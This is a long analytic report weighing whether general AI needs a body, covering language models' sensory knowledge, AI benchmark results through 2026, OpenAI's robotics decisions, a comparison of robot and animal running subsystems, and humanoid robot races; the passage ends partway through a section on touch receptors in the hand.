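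The evidence on sensory knowledge is mixed. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2023), Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models rate how alike pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations are. The ratings correlated with people's for every type of sensation, and the researchers recovered the colour wheel from them. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and models rate about 4,400 words. Models came closest to people on properties that have little to do with the senses, did worse on sensory properties, and did worst on properties related to movement. Models that had also trained on images did better on the visual properties. Text therefore seems to be a good record of most things people know, but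 a poor record of what they know through movement.

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta and a well-known critic of the language-first route, argues that text is also too small a record. In 2024 he estimated how much data reaches a four-year-old's brain through the eyes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about two million nerve fibres each carry perhaps ten bytes a second:

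$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \times 10 \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

He put the text used to train a large language model at about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, roughly a fiftieth of that.

The calculation counts all the signal the eye sends, however, and most of that signal repeats what the eye sent an instant before. A child blind from birth receives none of it, yet the blind girl Landau and Gleitman studied learned language, including the verbs for seeing. LeCun's figure also supports training on video as much as giving a machine a body.

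### Practice in software is fast and breaks nothing

OpenAI's best-known robot was a five-fingered hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021) reports that the hand's controller had 13,000 years of practice in simulation. The hand solved the cube 20% to 60% of the time.

One physical hand would have needed 13,000 years to get the same practice, and a hundred hands would have needed 130 years. Getting it within a year would have taken 13,000 hands working day and night, with people to repair them. Sutskever told Patel that even 100 robots are "a giant operation already" but produce little data.

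Work that is entirely digital has the same advantage and doesn't need to imitate physics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account that in November 2026 an engineer there had the company's model Claude Fable 5.2 design a prototype operating system. Anthropic says the model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days, and that the result boots on a laptop. If 1,000 copies worked the whole time, that is about 22 years of continuous work.

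A digital learner's speed helps most where a computer can check the result, as it can by running a program or verifying each step of a formal proof. A new adhesive or drug has to be tested in physical experiments, so the learner still depends on people to do them and write them up.

### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

The hardware limits directly affected OpenAI's choice of route. In July 2021, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed on a podcast that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. A spokesperson then told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision in October 2020.

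Zaremba's main reason for ending the robotics work was that OpenAI made great progress wherever it had plenty of data, and many fields had more than robotics. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him on the team's original plan, which was to go very far by combining data the robots generated themselves with reinforcement learning. By 2021 he had come to believe that pre-training on a large body of existing data gave "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". He also said that some components needed to reach AGI were missing. An OpenAI spokesperson added that the company could make faster progress in reinforcement learning by training on human feedback.

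Sutskever defended the decision to Patel two years later. He said that a company working on robots at the time of the decision had to become a robotics company, with a large staff to build and maintain them, and that even then there was "no path to data". He thought a path existed by 2023, but only for a company willing to build tens or hundreds of thousands of robots and improve them gradually as they did useful work.

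Zaremba said he believed in the robotics team's approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. Analytics India Magazine reported that he saw two ways forward for robots: collect a great deal of data, or first build video models as powerful as the text models. The second is close to what this report calls the combined route. Forbes reported in May 2024 that OpenAI was hiring for a new robotics team, so the company returned to robotics after its language models had succeeded.

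The episode is good evidence that robots were too few and too troublesome to learn from in 2020. It is weaker evidence about whether general intelligence needs a body, because a company can abandon robotics for lack of data even if general intelligence requires it. VentureBeat also pointed to the cost, as firms with more experience in robotics had already failed at it. *Bye Bye Bots* (2021), in the newsletter The Batch, noted that a fleet of robots can't generate enough data for current methods, while an infant learns from the experience of a single body. This suggests that the learning methods were at fault as well as the robots.

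### Letting the digital system help with the robots

If a system can do most intellectual work, it can do most of an engineer's work, including designing motors and writing control software. Supporters of the language-first route can therefore treat robotics as one of the first jobs for a general system rather than a step towards building one.

The Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells mainly for coding and office work, has already scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic as saying that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in AI research where general methods that use ever more computing power end up beating methods built on human expertise.

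AI research itself may speed up before robotics does. In another post, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework described that level as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The weak point in this argument is that robotics may not be held back by a lack of thinking. A better gearbox design still has to survive wear, and a 10,000-hour test takes nearly fourteen months, whoever designed the gearbox. Engineers can run many tests at once or use heavier loads to wear parts out faster, and a good model of friction would rule out many designs in advance. How much a digital AGI would speed up robotics depends on how much of the remaining work is design rather than manufacture and testing,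 and on whether anyone can collect data on touch, which text hardly records.

### Benchmarks that need no body

By late 2026, systems without bodies had reached or passed expert level on some of the hardest intellectual tests. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems written by specialists. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

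In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentioned a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In November, Mowshowitz had called it a claimed proof. A system can produce such a proof by reading and writing symbols, so we can't infer anything about physical skill from it.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is more relevant to the argument about embodiment because the system has to act. Each environment is an unfamiliar turn-based game on a flat grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, learn what its actions do, infer the goal, and plan. The games require only elementary ideas, such as that objects persist and move as units, and people can solve all of them. The score reflects both whether a system finishes and how efficiently it plays compared with people.

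Scores depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what the model wants to remember. With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The scores on that harness rose quickly:

| Reported | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
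| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The spring score comes from ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, whose title was out of date within months. The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the December scores from Faisal.

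GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with a different harness, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official setup made its models forget. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the other is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago.

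ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. At the highest reasoning setting it scored 62.7% for about $26,000. At the medium setting it scored 38.6% and cost more, about $48,000, because it took more actions and each one cost money.

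This result weakens one version of the embodied view. The best supported of the four arguments for embodiment was that agents find out what causes what by acting. Here, models that learned mostly from text and images do this faster than most people, in a world they have never seen. The argument still holds, but the acting can take place in a grid on a computer.

ARC-AGI-3 still doesn't test physical skill. OpenAI calls it "a benchmark of 2D puzzle games". The player sees the whole grid exactly, nothing changes until the player acts, and no object has weight, slips or bends. ARC Prize awarded its first mid-year prize to an entry from Tufa Labs in which a small language model turned the state of the game into Python variables and wrote code to play it. The models beat these games by turning them into symbols, which can't be done with Spiegel's example of sweeping a floor.

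### Spatial and physical reasoning

Some tests come closer to the physical world by asking models about videos of it. Jihan Yang and colleagues, in *Thinking in Space* (2024), showed models videos of the insides of real buildings and asked more than 5,000 questions about them, such as how far apart two objects were or which way to turn on a route. People averaged 79%, 33 points above the best model. The gap was smaller for estimating distances and sizes in metres, which people do badly. The models often went wrong when they had to switch from the camera's point of view to someone else's, which matters because reaching for something depends on where it is relative to the body. Asking the models to reason step by step in words didn't help, but having them make a rough map of the room first improved their judgment of distance.

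*IntPhys 2* (Florian Bordes and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that break the laws of physics. Its videos show objects behaving normally or doing something impossible, such as vanishing or passing through a solid barrier. People spotted the impossible events almost perfectly, while most models did no better than guessing.

These results are for models that companies have since replaced. By late 2025, *Cambrian-S*, by a team that included several of the *Thinking in Space* researchers, had already reported a gain of about 30 points on that test from training on spatial questions. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 80% within 2026, which is another reason not to read the older gaps as current. ARC-AGI-3 does compare people with models from 2026, but on flat grids where the player sees everything from above. A model could do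 better than people there and still lose track of a mug when the camera moves. Even a perfect score on videos would show only that a model can judge a movement, and the model would still have to carry one out.

### Whether second-hand knowledge is shallow

The main objection comes from Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who describe language models as "doomed to a shallow understanding" in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022). They argue that language is a compressed way of passing on knowledge, and that it works because speaker and listener already share a nonlinguistic understanding of the world, which someone who has only the words lacks.

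Several predictions based on this objection have failed. In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that everybody knows an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Text-trained models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis described asking GPT-3 how to get a dining table through a doorway too narrow for it. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Later models suggest tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs.

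The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Metaculus used as one of its conditions, was meant to require common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", a reader has to work out what "it" refers to, which seems to take some knowledge of how objects fit inside one another. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023), systems built on language models had scored above 90% by 2019.

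Critics reply that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. They have a point about some tests, such as PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks like applying eyeshadow without a brush. Humans score about 95% on PIQA, and GPT-3 reached about 83% in 2020, but OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have been in the model's training data. Bakshi argues more generally that gains on benchmarks "do not constitute evidence that the structural requirements for general intelligence have been met".

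Bakshi's own standard makes that claim hard to maintain indefinitely. He counts something as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. A missing requirement should therefore show up as a failure somewhere, and each class of tasks that models master leaves fewer where that failure could appear. He also offers five predictions and says which results would refute them.

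The predictions about physical skill have lasted better. A person still has to sweep Spiegel's floor, and Xu and colleagues found that models differed most from people on the properties of words that involve movement. One prediction about intellectual work had also held up by late 2025. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, it would be because people couldn't rely on them. In a second interview with Patel in November 2025, according to Calcalist, he described models that do brilliantly on tests but are fragile in real use. By then he had left OpenAI to found his own company. He thought AI needed a new principle for generalising the way people do, but he did not suggest that it needed a body.

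## Is the shortfall in the parts or in how they work together?

Critics of the language-first route have been right most often about physical skill, which in a robot depends on hardware as well as training. If robots lag behind animals because their batteries, motors and sensors are worse, progress has to wait for better components. But if the components are good enough and engineers don't yet know how to combine them, better design and software could close much of the gap.

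In their *Science Robotics* review *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) examined whether robots fall short because of their parts or because of how those parts work together. They studied running because engineers have built legged robots for decades and biologists have measured running animals in detail. They concluded that most of the robots' parts are good enough, and that animals outrun robots because animals' parts work better together.

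### How the comparison worked

Burden and colleagues used "running" for any gait in which the feet repeatedly touch and leave the ground, including walking and jumping. They compared whole animals with whole robots, then compared five subsystems (power, frame, actuators, sensors and control) one at a time. Most of the subsystem comparisons were per kilogram, so that they could include animals as different in size as a cockroach and a horse. They counted only technology that already works in a runner that carries everything it needs. They left out spider silk, for example, because no animal uses it as a leg, even though it is very strong.

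The researchers chose representative animals and machines instead of averaging every published measurement, because they found no principled way to weight measurements from such different runners. The result therefore depends partly on which animals and machines they chose.

They judged whole runners by range, agility and robustness. Range is how far a runner can go on the energy it carries. Cornell's Ranger held the record for a legged robot on one battery charge, having walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours while using half as much energy as a person to move each kilogram a given distance. But its designers had built it for that record. Batteries made up 23% of its mass, more than twice the usual share, and it walked on a smooth track where a small rock could have tripped it.

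Agility covers speed, jumping and turning. In 2024 the fastest robots were approaching the speed of animals their size on regular ground, but they fell further behind on rough or soft ground.

Robustness is the ability to keep range and agility when the body or the surroundings change. A horse can run at every stage from birth to adulthood, even as its mass increases about twentyfold. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight. Many lizards and insects shed an appendage to distract a predator, then run away. Robots' performance, by contrast, drops steeply when they carry a heavy load or have a damaged limb.

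The review's diagram comparing whole runners shows rough positions, not measured scores. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the review, Burden explains that the available measures of agility and robustness were inadequate and that the team didn't want to start arguments by ranking their colleagues' robots. Hardly anyone in 2024 would have disputed that animals run better, so the team relied on that agreement.

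### The five subsystems

The comparison of parts does have numbers. The main ones come from Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*:

| Subsystem | Measure | Animal | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 | 0.2 (battery), 2.7 (petrol engine) |
| Power | Power delivered (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 10.9 (battery), 0.2 (petrol engine) |
| Power | Refuelling rate (kW/kg) | 0.8 | 0.2 (battery), 28,500 (petrol engine) |
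| Frame | Strength for its weight (kPa m³/kg) | under 90 (bone, insect cuticle) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuators | Peak torque (Nm/kg) | 6 to 133 | 14 to 164 |
| Actuators | Power (W/kg) | 50 to 350 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Sensors | Number of strain sensors | 100 to 10,000 | about 10 |
| Sensors | Smallest detectable strain | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Control | Connections between neurons | $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ | $10^{7}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{8}$ |

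Animals are far ahead of robots in stored energy and in the number of strain sensors and connections between neurons. Robots match or beat animals in nearly everything else.

The review's text puts the battery's disadvantage in "useful" energy at 50-fold, but about 33-fold is the better figure. Fat tissue holds about 9.5 kWh per kilogram, roughly 50 times as much as the average robot battery in the supplement (0.19). The body loses about 30% of that energy when it turns fat into ATP, the molecule that powers muscle. That leaves 6.7 kWh per kilogram, which is about 33 times the battery's figure when rounded to 0.2. The 50-fold figure probably leaves out this loss.

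Motors can match muscle in power per kilogram, but in a working leg they don't exceed it tenfold. The figure of 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram is for a bare motor, without the gearing it needs to move a leg. The supplement also lists three actuators in which the motor drives a joint through a spring and either gears or a screw, and these deliver 94 to 426 watts per kilogram, about the same as muscle. Many of the motor figures are also short-term maxima, because a motor at full power soon overheats.

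The review gives people about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, but its supplement gives 20,000 and 5,000. Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal's 2020 estimate of about 230,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres in human skin supports the larger figure for touch. A robot usually has one angle sensor per joint, so it has far fewer sensors than a person by either set of figures. Burden and colleagues think this makes robots somewhat less agile and less robust, since an animal can lose a few sensors without noticing. Having fewer sensors probably matters more for hands than for legs.

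Control is the hardest subsystem to compare. Burden and colleagues counted neurons and connections only on chips that imitate the brain's electrical pulses, the largest of which has about as many neurons as a cockroach. Most robots use ordinary processors, which can run much larger artificial networks. In the supplement, Burden and colleagues justify leaving out ordinary processors partly on the grounds that no robot at the time ran better than an animal. In his commentary, Burden concedes that the comparison is probably unfair, although he thinks a fairer one would favour the brain even more.

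Communication inside the body is easier to assess. A standing runner is roughly a pendulum balanced upside down, and control theory gives the least information a controller needs to keep such a pendulum from falling. If $l$ is the length of the leg and the controller updates every $d$ seconds, each update has to carry at least

$$H = \log_2\!\left(1 + d\sqrt{g/l}\right) \text{ bits}$$

With frequent updates, staying upright on a leg one metre long takes about 4.5 bits of information a second. On a cockroach's 2-centimetre leg it takes about 32. A single nerve fibre can carry up to 1,000 bits a second, so nerves and cables both have far more capacity than staying upright requires. Delay is a more serious constraint on animals. A signal takes about 8 milliseconds to travel a metre of fast nerve, while a common type of robot network can update a hundred motors in a tenth of a millisecond.

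### Stored energy in a 100-kilogram body

A worked example shows how much the energy gap matters. The supplement estimates a land mammal's fat as $0.075\,M^{1.19}$ kilograms, where $M$ is its body mass, which gives 18 kilograms for a mass of 100. Four research robots with four legs carried batteries that averaged 9% of their mass. For two bodies of 100 kilograms, the stored energy is therefore

$$\text{fat: } 18 \times 6.7 \approx 120 \text{ kWh} \qquad \text{battery: } 9 \times 0.2 = 1.8 \text{ kWh}$$

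The animal holds 67 times as much, because it has a better fuel and carries twice as much of it.

Muscles turn some of that energy into heat rather than movement. Burden and colleagues put the efficiency of muscle fibre at about 30% in most animals, but don't say whether that is a fraction of the energy in the fat or in the ATP. It is probably the ATP, because turning fat into ATP is about 70% efficient, and 30% of 70% is 21%, close to the 20 to 25% that physiologists usually quote for the whole chain from food to movement. The 120 kWh already accounts for the conversion of fat to ATP, so the muscles would deliver about 36 kWh of work. If the 30% referred to the energy in the fat, they would deliver about 52 kWh.

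Motors waste less energy. Burden and colleagues say their efficiency can exceed 90%, which would give 1.6 kWh of work from the battery, but that figure is again for the motor alone. Kashiri, Abate and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview on Principles for Energy Efficient Robot Locomotion*, put a motor at about 80% and the same motor with a typical gearbox at 40%, which would give 0.7 kWh. After these corrections, the animal can do 22 to 50 times as much work as the robot.

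How far each can go also depends on the cost of transport $c$, which here counts all the energy used, not only the work done at the joints. The distance is the stored energy divided by $cMg$. At a person's cost of 0.2, the 18 kilograms of fat would in principle last for about 3,100 kilometres of walking, and the battery for 33. Kashiri and colleagues give a cost of about 0.7 for Cassie, a two-legged robot with springs in its legs, and about 2 for Asimo. At those costs the battery would last for 9 and 3 kilometres.

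The gap in range is therefore mainly due to storage, which is a property of a part. Burden accepts this as an exception to the review's conclusion, but points out that the exception disappears if there are petrol stations or electrical outlets along the way. Refuelling limits animals too. People who run every day for a hundred days are limited to about 40 kilometres a day by how slowly they digest food.

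A standing robot also uses a lot of energy. Walk-Man, a humanoid designed for disaster response, drew about 420 watts while standing still, and 387 of those went to its cameras, computers and motor electronics. At that rate, 1.8 kWh would last a little over four hours. A resting person uses 60 to 80 watts.

### Why better parts can make a worse runner

Burden and colleagues name four obstacles to building a good running robot from good parts: trade-offs, emergence, the number of possible designs, and the lack of ways to measure what engineers want.

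Gears are a good example of a trade-off. With a gear ratio of $N$, a motor pushes $N$ times as hard at the joint, but its rotor is $N^2$ times as hard to speed up or stop:

$$J_{joint} = N^2 J_{rotor}$$

One factor of $N$ arises because the rotor turns $N$ times as fast as the joint, and the other because the gearbox multiplies the rotor's resistance by $N$ at the joint. Through a 100-to-1 gearbox, a small rotor with an inertia of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ kg m² has about the same inertia at the joint as a one-kilogram weight on the end of a 70-centimetre rod. When the foot hits the ground, the leg has to stop that weight before any controller can react. Engineers who choose the gearbox with the highest torque per kilogram therefore get a stiff leg that wastes energy at every step. With a ratio of about 6 to 1, close to the one in MIT's Cheetah robot, the inertia at the joint is nearly 300 times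 smaller, but the motor has to be bigger to produce the same torque.

Kaushik Jayaram, who worked on the review, gives another example in CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet)*. He helped build HAMR-Jr, a robot that fits on a penny and runs about as fast as a cheetah for its size. It is worse at moving sideways and crossing bumps, both of which a cockroach does easily.

In emergence, the reverse of a trade-off, a combination can do something that none of its parts can do alone. A spring between the gearbox and the leg absorbs impacts before they reach the rotor. It also lets the controller measure force from how far the spring has stretched. The actuator then has high torque but still gives way when pushed, which is hard to achieve with a motor and gearbox alone.

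Engineers usually discover these interactions only by building or simulating the whole machine, and there are too many possible machines to try. A design with 20 choices and five options for each allows about $10^{14}$ different robots. A computer testing 10,000 of them every second would need about 300 years, not counting the time needed to find the best way to control each one.

The search is harder still because abilities such as agility on a rocky hillside have no agreed measure. Engineers can improve a motor's power per kilogram because everybody agrees on how to measure it. Burden thinks the usual measures of parts may be the wrong ones, since they evidently don't predict how well the whole runner performs.

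Burden and colleagues support their conclusion with a thought experiment about a "fat-burning, carbon-fibered, muscle-bound monstrosity" that uses the best part from biology or engineering in every position. Nobody could build this machine, but it could be simulated with a frame that never breaks, motors that produce exactly the torque requested, and perfect information about its own body and the ground. The researchers suspect it still wouldn't approach an animal's agility or robustness, because nobody knows how to design and control it. They didn't run the simulation, so this is an expert guess.

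Their other example is a parasitic wasp that, they say, flies, feeds and finds hosts with fewer than 400 neurons. If so, good movement needs far less computing than people assume, given the right body. But Alexey Polilov's *The Smallest Insects Evolve Anucleate Neurons* (2012), which they cite, reports that most of the wasp's 7,400 or so neurons lose their nuclei before it becomes an adult, and that about 7,000 of these cells remain. The wasp probably flies with several thousand working neurons, which is still under 1% of a cockroach's total.

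Measurements of energy use are better evidence. *Minimally Actuated Walking* (Schroeder and Bertram, 2018) notes that the motors in robots like Asimo are at least 3 to 5 times as efficient as mammalian muscle, yet such a robot can use over ten times as much energy as a person to walk. The robot must be doing far more work than the person to cover the same ground. Some of the difference comes from electronics, which used about half of Walk-Man's power. Kashiri and colleagues put Walk-Man's energy use at seven times a person's even with the electronics excluded, and they attribute this to its high gear ratios and lack of springs. Cassie also has electric motors, but its designers used springs, light toes and a leg that shares the work evenly between motors to bring its energy use down to about a third of Asimo's.

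Robot rats show the same pattern. Siddall (2023), *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research*, reviews about a dozen prototypes. Those with power figures, mostly estimated from their batteries, use an average of 13.4 watts, while a rat running hard uses about 7. One four-legged prototype weighs 220 grams, about the same as a small rat, and uses 12 watts to move at 0.2 metres a second. But Siddall calculates that ordinary motors and a 50-gram battery could in principle power an hour of hard running.

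Some roboticists blame the parts. Kim, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Architected Soft Actuators for Artificial Musculoskeletal Systems*, argue that robots lack animals' robustness and efficiency because robot hardware doesn't reproduce the mechanics of animal bodies. A muscle is soft, fits into odd spaces and stiffens when it works, and torque per kilogram doesn't measure any of these properties. Kim and colleagues built an artificial muscle with some of them by 3D-printing a flexible shaft and bellows around a small motor. Three of these muscles can make a human-sized leg kick a ball. But each produces at most 23 watts per kilogram, less than half of the lowest value for muscle in Burden's table. They report that this is still far more than other soft artificial muscles produce once pumps and power supplies are included.

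This is a gap in the argument that the parts are good enough, because Burden and colleagues reached that conclusion by elimination, which works only if their list of properties is complete. They would probably reply that softness matters because of how it interacts with everything else, so a better muscle is partly a better way of combining the parts. They recommend that engineers build "functional subunits", which combine actuator, sensor, frame and some control. Jayaram's laboratory has built a small robot called CLARI along these lines, in which each leg has its own motor, sensors and circuitry.

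### Growth, repair and graceful failure

The review treats growing from a single cell, self-repair and carrying the machinery for reproduction as burdens that animals have and robots don't, so animals get no credit for them in the table. This is reasonable when comparing how they perform in a race, but less reasonable when comparing them over a working life.

An adult takes about 10,000 steps a day. Over 50 years that is around 180 million steps, or 90 million impacts on each leg. Metal and carbon fibre accumulate tiny cracks under repeated loads and eventually break. Bone cracks too, but cells keep replacing the damaged material, and bone grows thicker where the load is heavier. Carbon fibre is listed in the table as about six times as strong as bone for its weight, but that figure applies to new material. The artificial muscle from Kim and colleagues lasted through a test without losing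 performance, but the test was only 700 cycles, compared with 90 million impacts on each leg.

Engineers have made some progress on repair. *Self-Healing Soft Pneumatic Robots* (Terryn et al., 2017) describes soft grippers and artificial muscles made from a rubbery polymer that closes its own cuts when heated. This helps with skins and soft fingers more than with gears and bearings. For most robots, someone still has to replace the broken part, which is quick when a spare is available, whereas a broken human leg takes months to heal.

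Robots may also do better without growth, because engineers can rebuild their bodies. Between the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 and a sprint competition that August, they gave a humanoid called Lightning legs that were 10 centimetres longer, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Animals can't be rebuilt like this, but they keep moving well while their limbs lengthen, their weight changes and their muscles tire.

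A body fails gracefully if it gets worse gradually instead of stopping, and this depends more on software than one might expect. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot's legs in several ways. The robot already had a map of thousands of gaits computed in simulation. It tried promising ones and in less than two minutes found one that worked. Its hardware was ordinary, but it coped with the damage because its controller had alternatives. A biped that loses a leg can at best hop, so having six legs also helped.

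### The humanoid races in Beijing

Beijing's two humanoid half-marathons are the best-known test of progress since the review. Twenty-one robots started the first, in April 2025, and six finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Many fell, and some robots' heads came off. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators guided the robots throughout. The winner, Tiangong, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

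On 19 April 2026 the field grew to 105 teams, and Lightning, built by the smartphone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without remote control. That is about 7 metres a second, and nearly seven minutes faster than Jacob Kiplimo's human record of 57:20. Another Lightning, under remote control, finished in 48:19. The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026) describes most of the help that the organisers allowed:

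- Teams could change batteries at set stations.
- About 60% of the robots ran under remote control, and the organisers multiplied their times by 1.2.
- Robots started at least 30 seconds apart to prevent collisions.
- People could rescue robots that fell, overheated or left the course.

The fastest remote-controlled robot hit a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people helped it up. Others tripped over kerbs or gave off smoke. The robots ran in lanes separate from the human runners, and the morning was cool, at 10°C.

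Battery changes make it hard to treat the result as a test of range. People's Daily's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026) reports swaps of under ten seconds, compared with several minutes and a restart for earlier robots. A 60-kilogram robot with a cost of transport of 1, half of Asimo's, would use about 3.4 kWh over the distance. Without swaps, it would have to start with 17 kilograms of battery at 0.2 kWh per kilogram, more than a quarter of its weight. A top human runner covers the distance on energy already stored in the body.

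Humanoids doing ordinary work last a few hours on a charge, according to their manufacturers. Unitree quotes about two hours for its G1. Boston Dynamics quotes about four for the version of Atlas it unveiled in January 2026, which can change its own batteries. Figure quotes five hours for the Figure 03, which has a 2.3 kWh battery. At that rate the Figure 03 draws an average of 460 watts, and in five hours it uses most of the energy a person gets from a day's food.

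Sprinting improved as quickly. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. The Indian Express reports that the winning time a year earlier was 21.50 seconds. The robots were much worse at stopping. After the final they collapsed one by one, and Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) reports that some left on stretchers.

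### Whether the 2024 verdict still holds

Part of the review's claim about agility is out of date. In 2024 people could outrun any humanoid, but the best humanoids now beat the best people on flat courses from 100 metres to a half-marathon. People are slow runners for their size, though. *Running Energetics in the Pronghorn Antelope* (Lindstedt et al., 1991) cites a pronghorn, an animal of roughly 50 kilograms, that ran 11 kilometres in 10 minutes. That is about 18 metres a second, more than two and a half times Lightning's pace. The review's claims about range and robustness have held up better. The robots needed fresh batteries during the half-marathon, and a kerb could still make one fall.

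The races also give evidence for both explanations of why robots lagged. People's Daily reports that many teams ran the same commercial robot with very different results, depending on their software. Because the parts were identical, the difference had to lie in how the teams used them, as Burden and colleagues would expect. But teams also credited better materials and cooling for the leap between 2025 and 2026. Liquid and air cooling lowered joint temperatures from 70–80°C to about 60°C. The table of parts largely hides this heat limit because it lists short-term maxima. Caixin Global's *Chinese built robot wins Beijing half marathon* (2026) adds that Honor's robot has motors with a peak torque of 400 newton-metres, and that the team ran 40,000 tests over 3,000 kilometres.

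A gait from the August games shows why parts and integration are hard to separate. Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final with its hands held up near its face. Han Gang, an engineer at its maker, explains in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that the team had planned a human arm swing, but fast swinging would have overheated the shoulder joints. Training in simulation instead produced a posture that spared them, so software made up for a weakness in a part.

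Burden and colleagues' conclusion is best read as a claim about where effort is most useful, and results from the past two years support it reasonably well for flat ground. Ordinary motors, batteries and processors turned out to be capable of much more than robots were getting from them in 2024. It is still unclear whether the same is true on rough ground, because a marked road hardly tests what animals do best.

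A fair test would use a course with rubble, mud and steps, one battery charge and no human help. Engineers could run robots and animals of similar weight over it, then repeat it with a load and with one joint disabled. To separate the causes, several teams could run the same robot with different software, then run the same software on robots with better motors or more sensors, and compare which change helps more.

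Researchers could also run the thought experiment as a simulation. If a simulated runner with perfect parts learned to cross broken ground like a goat, that would count against the review's main argument, and real robots would need better hardware. If it still stumbled after long training, the shortfall would be in our knowledge of how to design and control a body. Either result would mean little unless the simulator modeled mud and loose stones accurately.

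## How much do touch and body sense matter to skilled hands?

Humanoids now run half-marathons faster than people, with a tiny fraction of an animal's sensors, but handling objects may require more sensing. The fingers usually hide the points of contact from view, and people rely on touch and proprioception instead. Text and video record neither sense. If skilled handwork depends on them, a system trained on text and video will lack something that more text and video can't supply.

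### What the skin of the hand reports

Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden has studied touch since the 1970s. He and Åke Vallbo inserted fine electrodes into volunteers' arm nerves and recorded from single fibres while pressing on the skin to see which ones responded. *Tactile Sensibility in the Human Hand* (1979) estimates that about 17,000 touch-sensitive fibres serve the hairless skin of the palm and fingers, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. The fibres end in mechanoreceptors, which respond to pressure, stretch or vibration.

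Some fibres keep firing for as long as the pressure lasts, while others fire only when it changes. Some respond to a spot a few millimetres wide, and others to touch across much of a finger or the palm. The combinations give four types:

| Ending | Share of fibres | When it fires | Area | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meissner corpuscle | 43% | Pressure changes | Small | Faint vibration as an object starts to slip |
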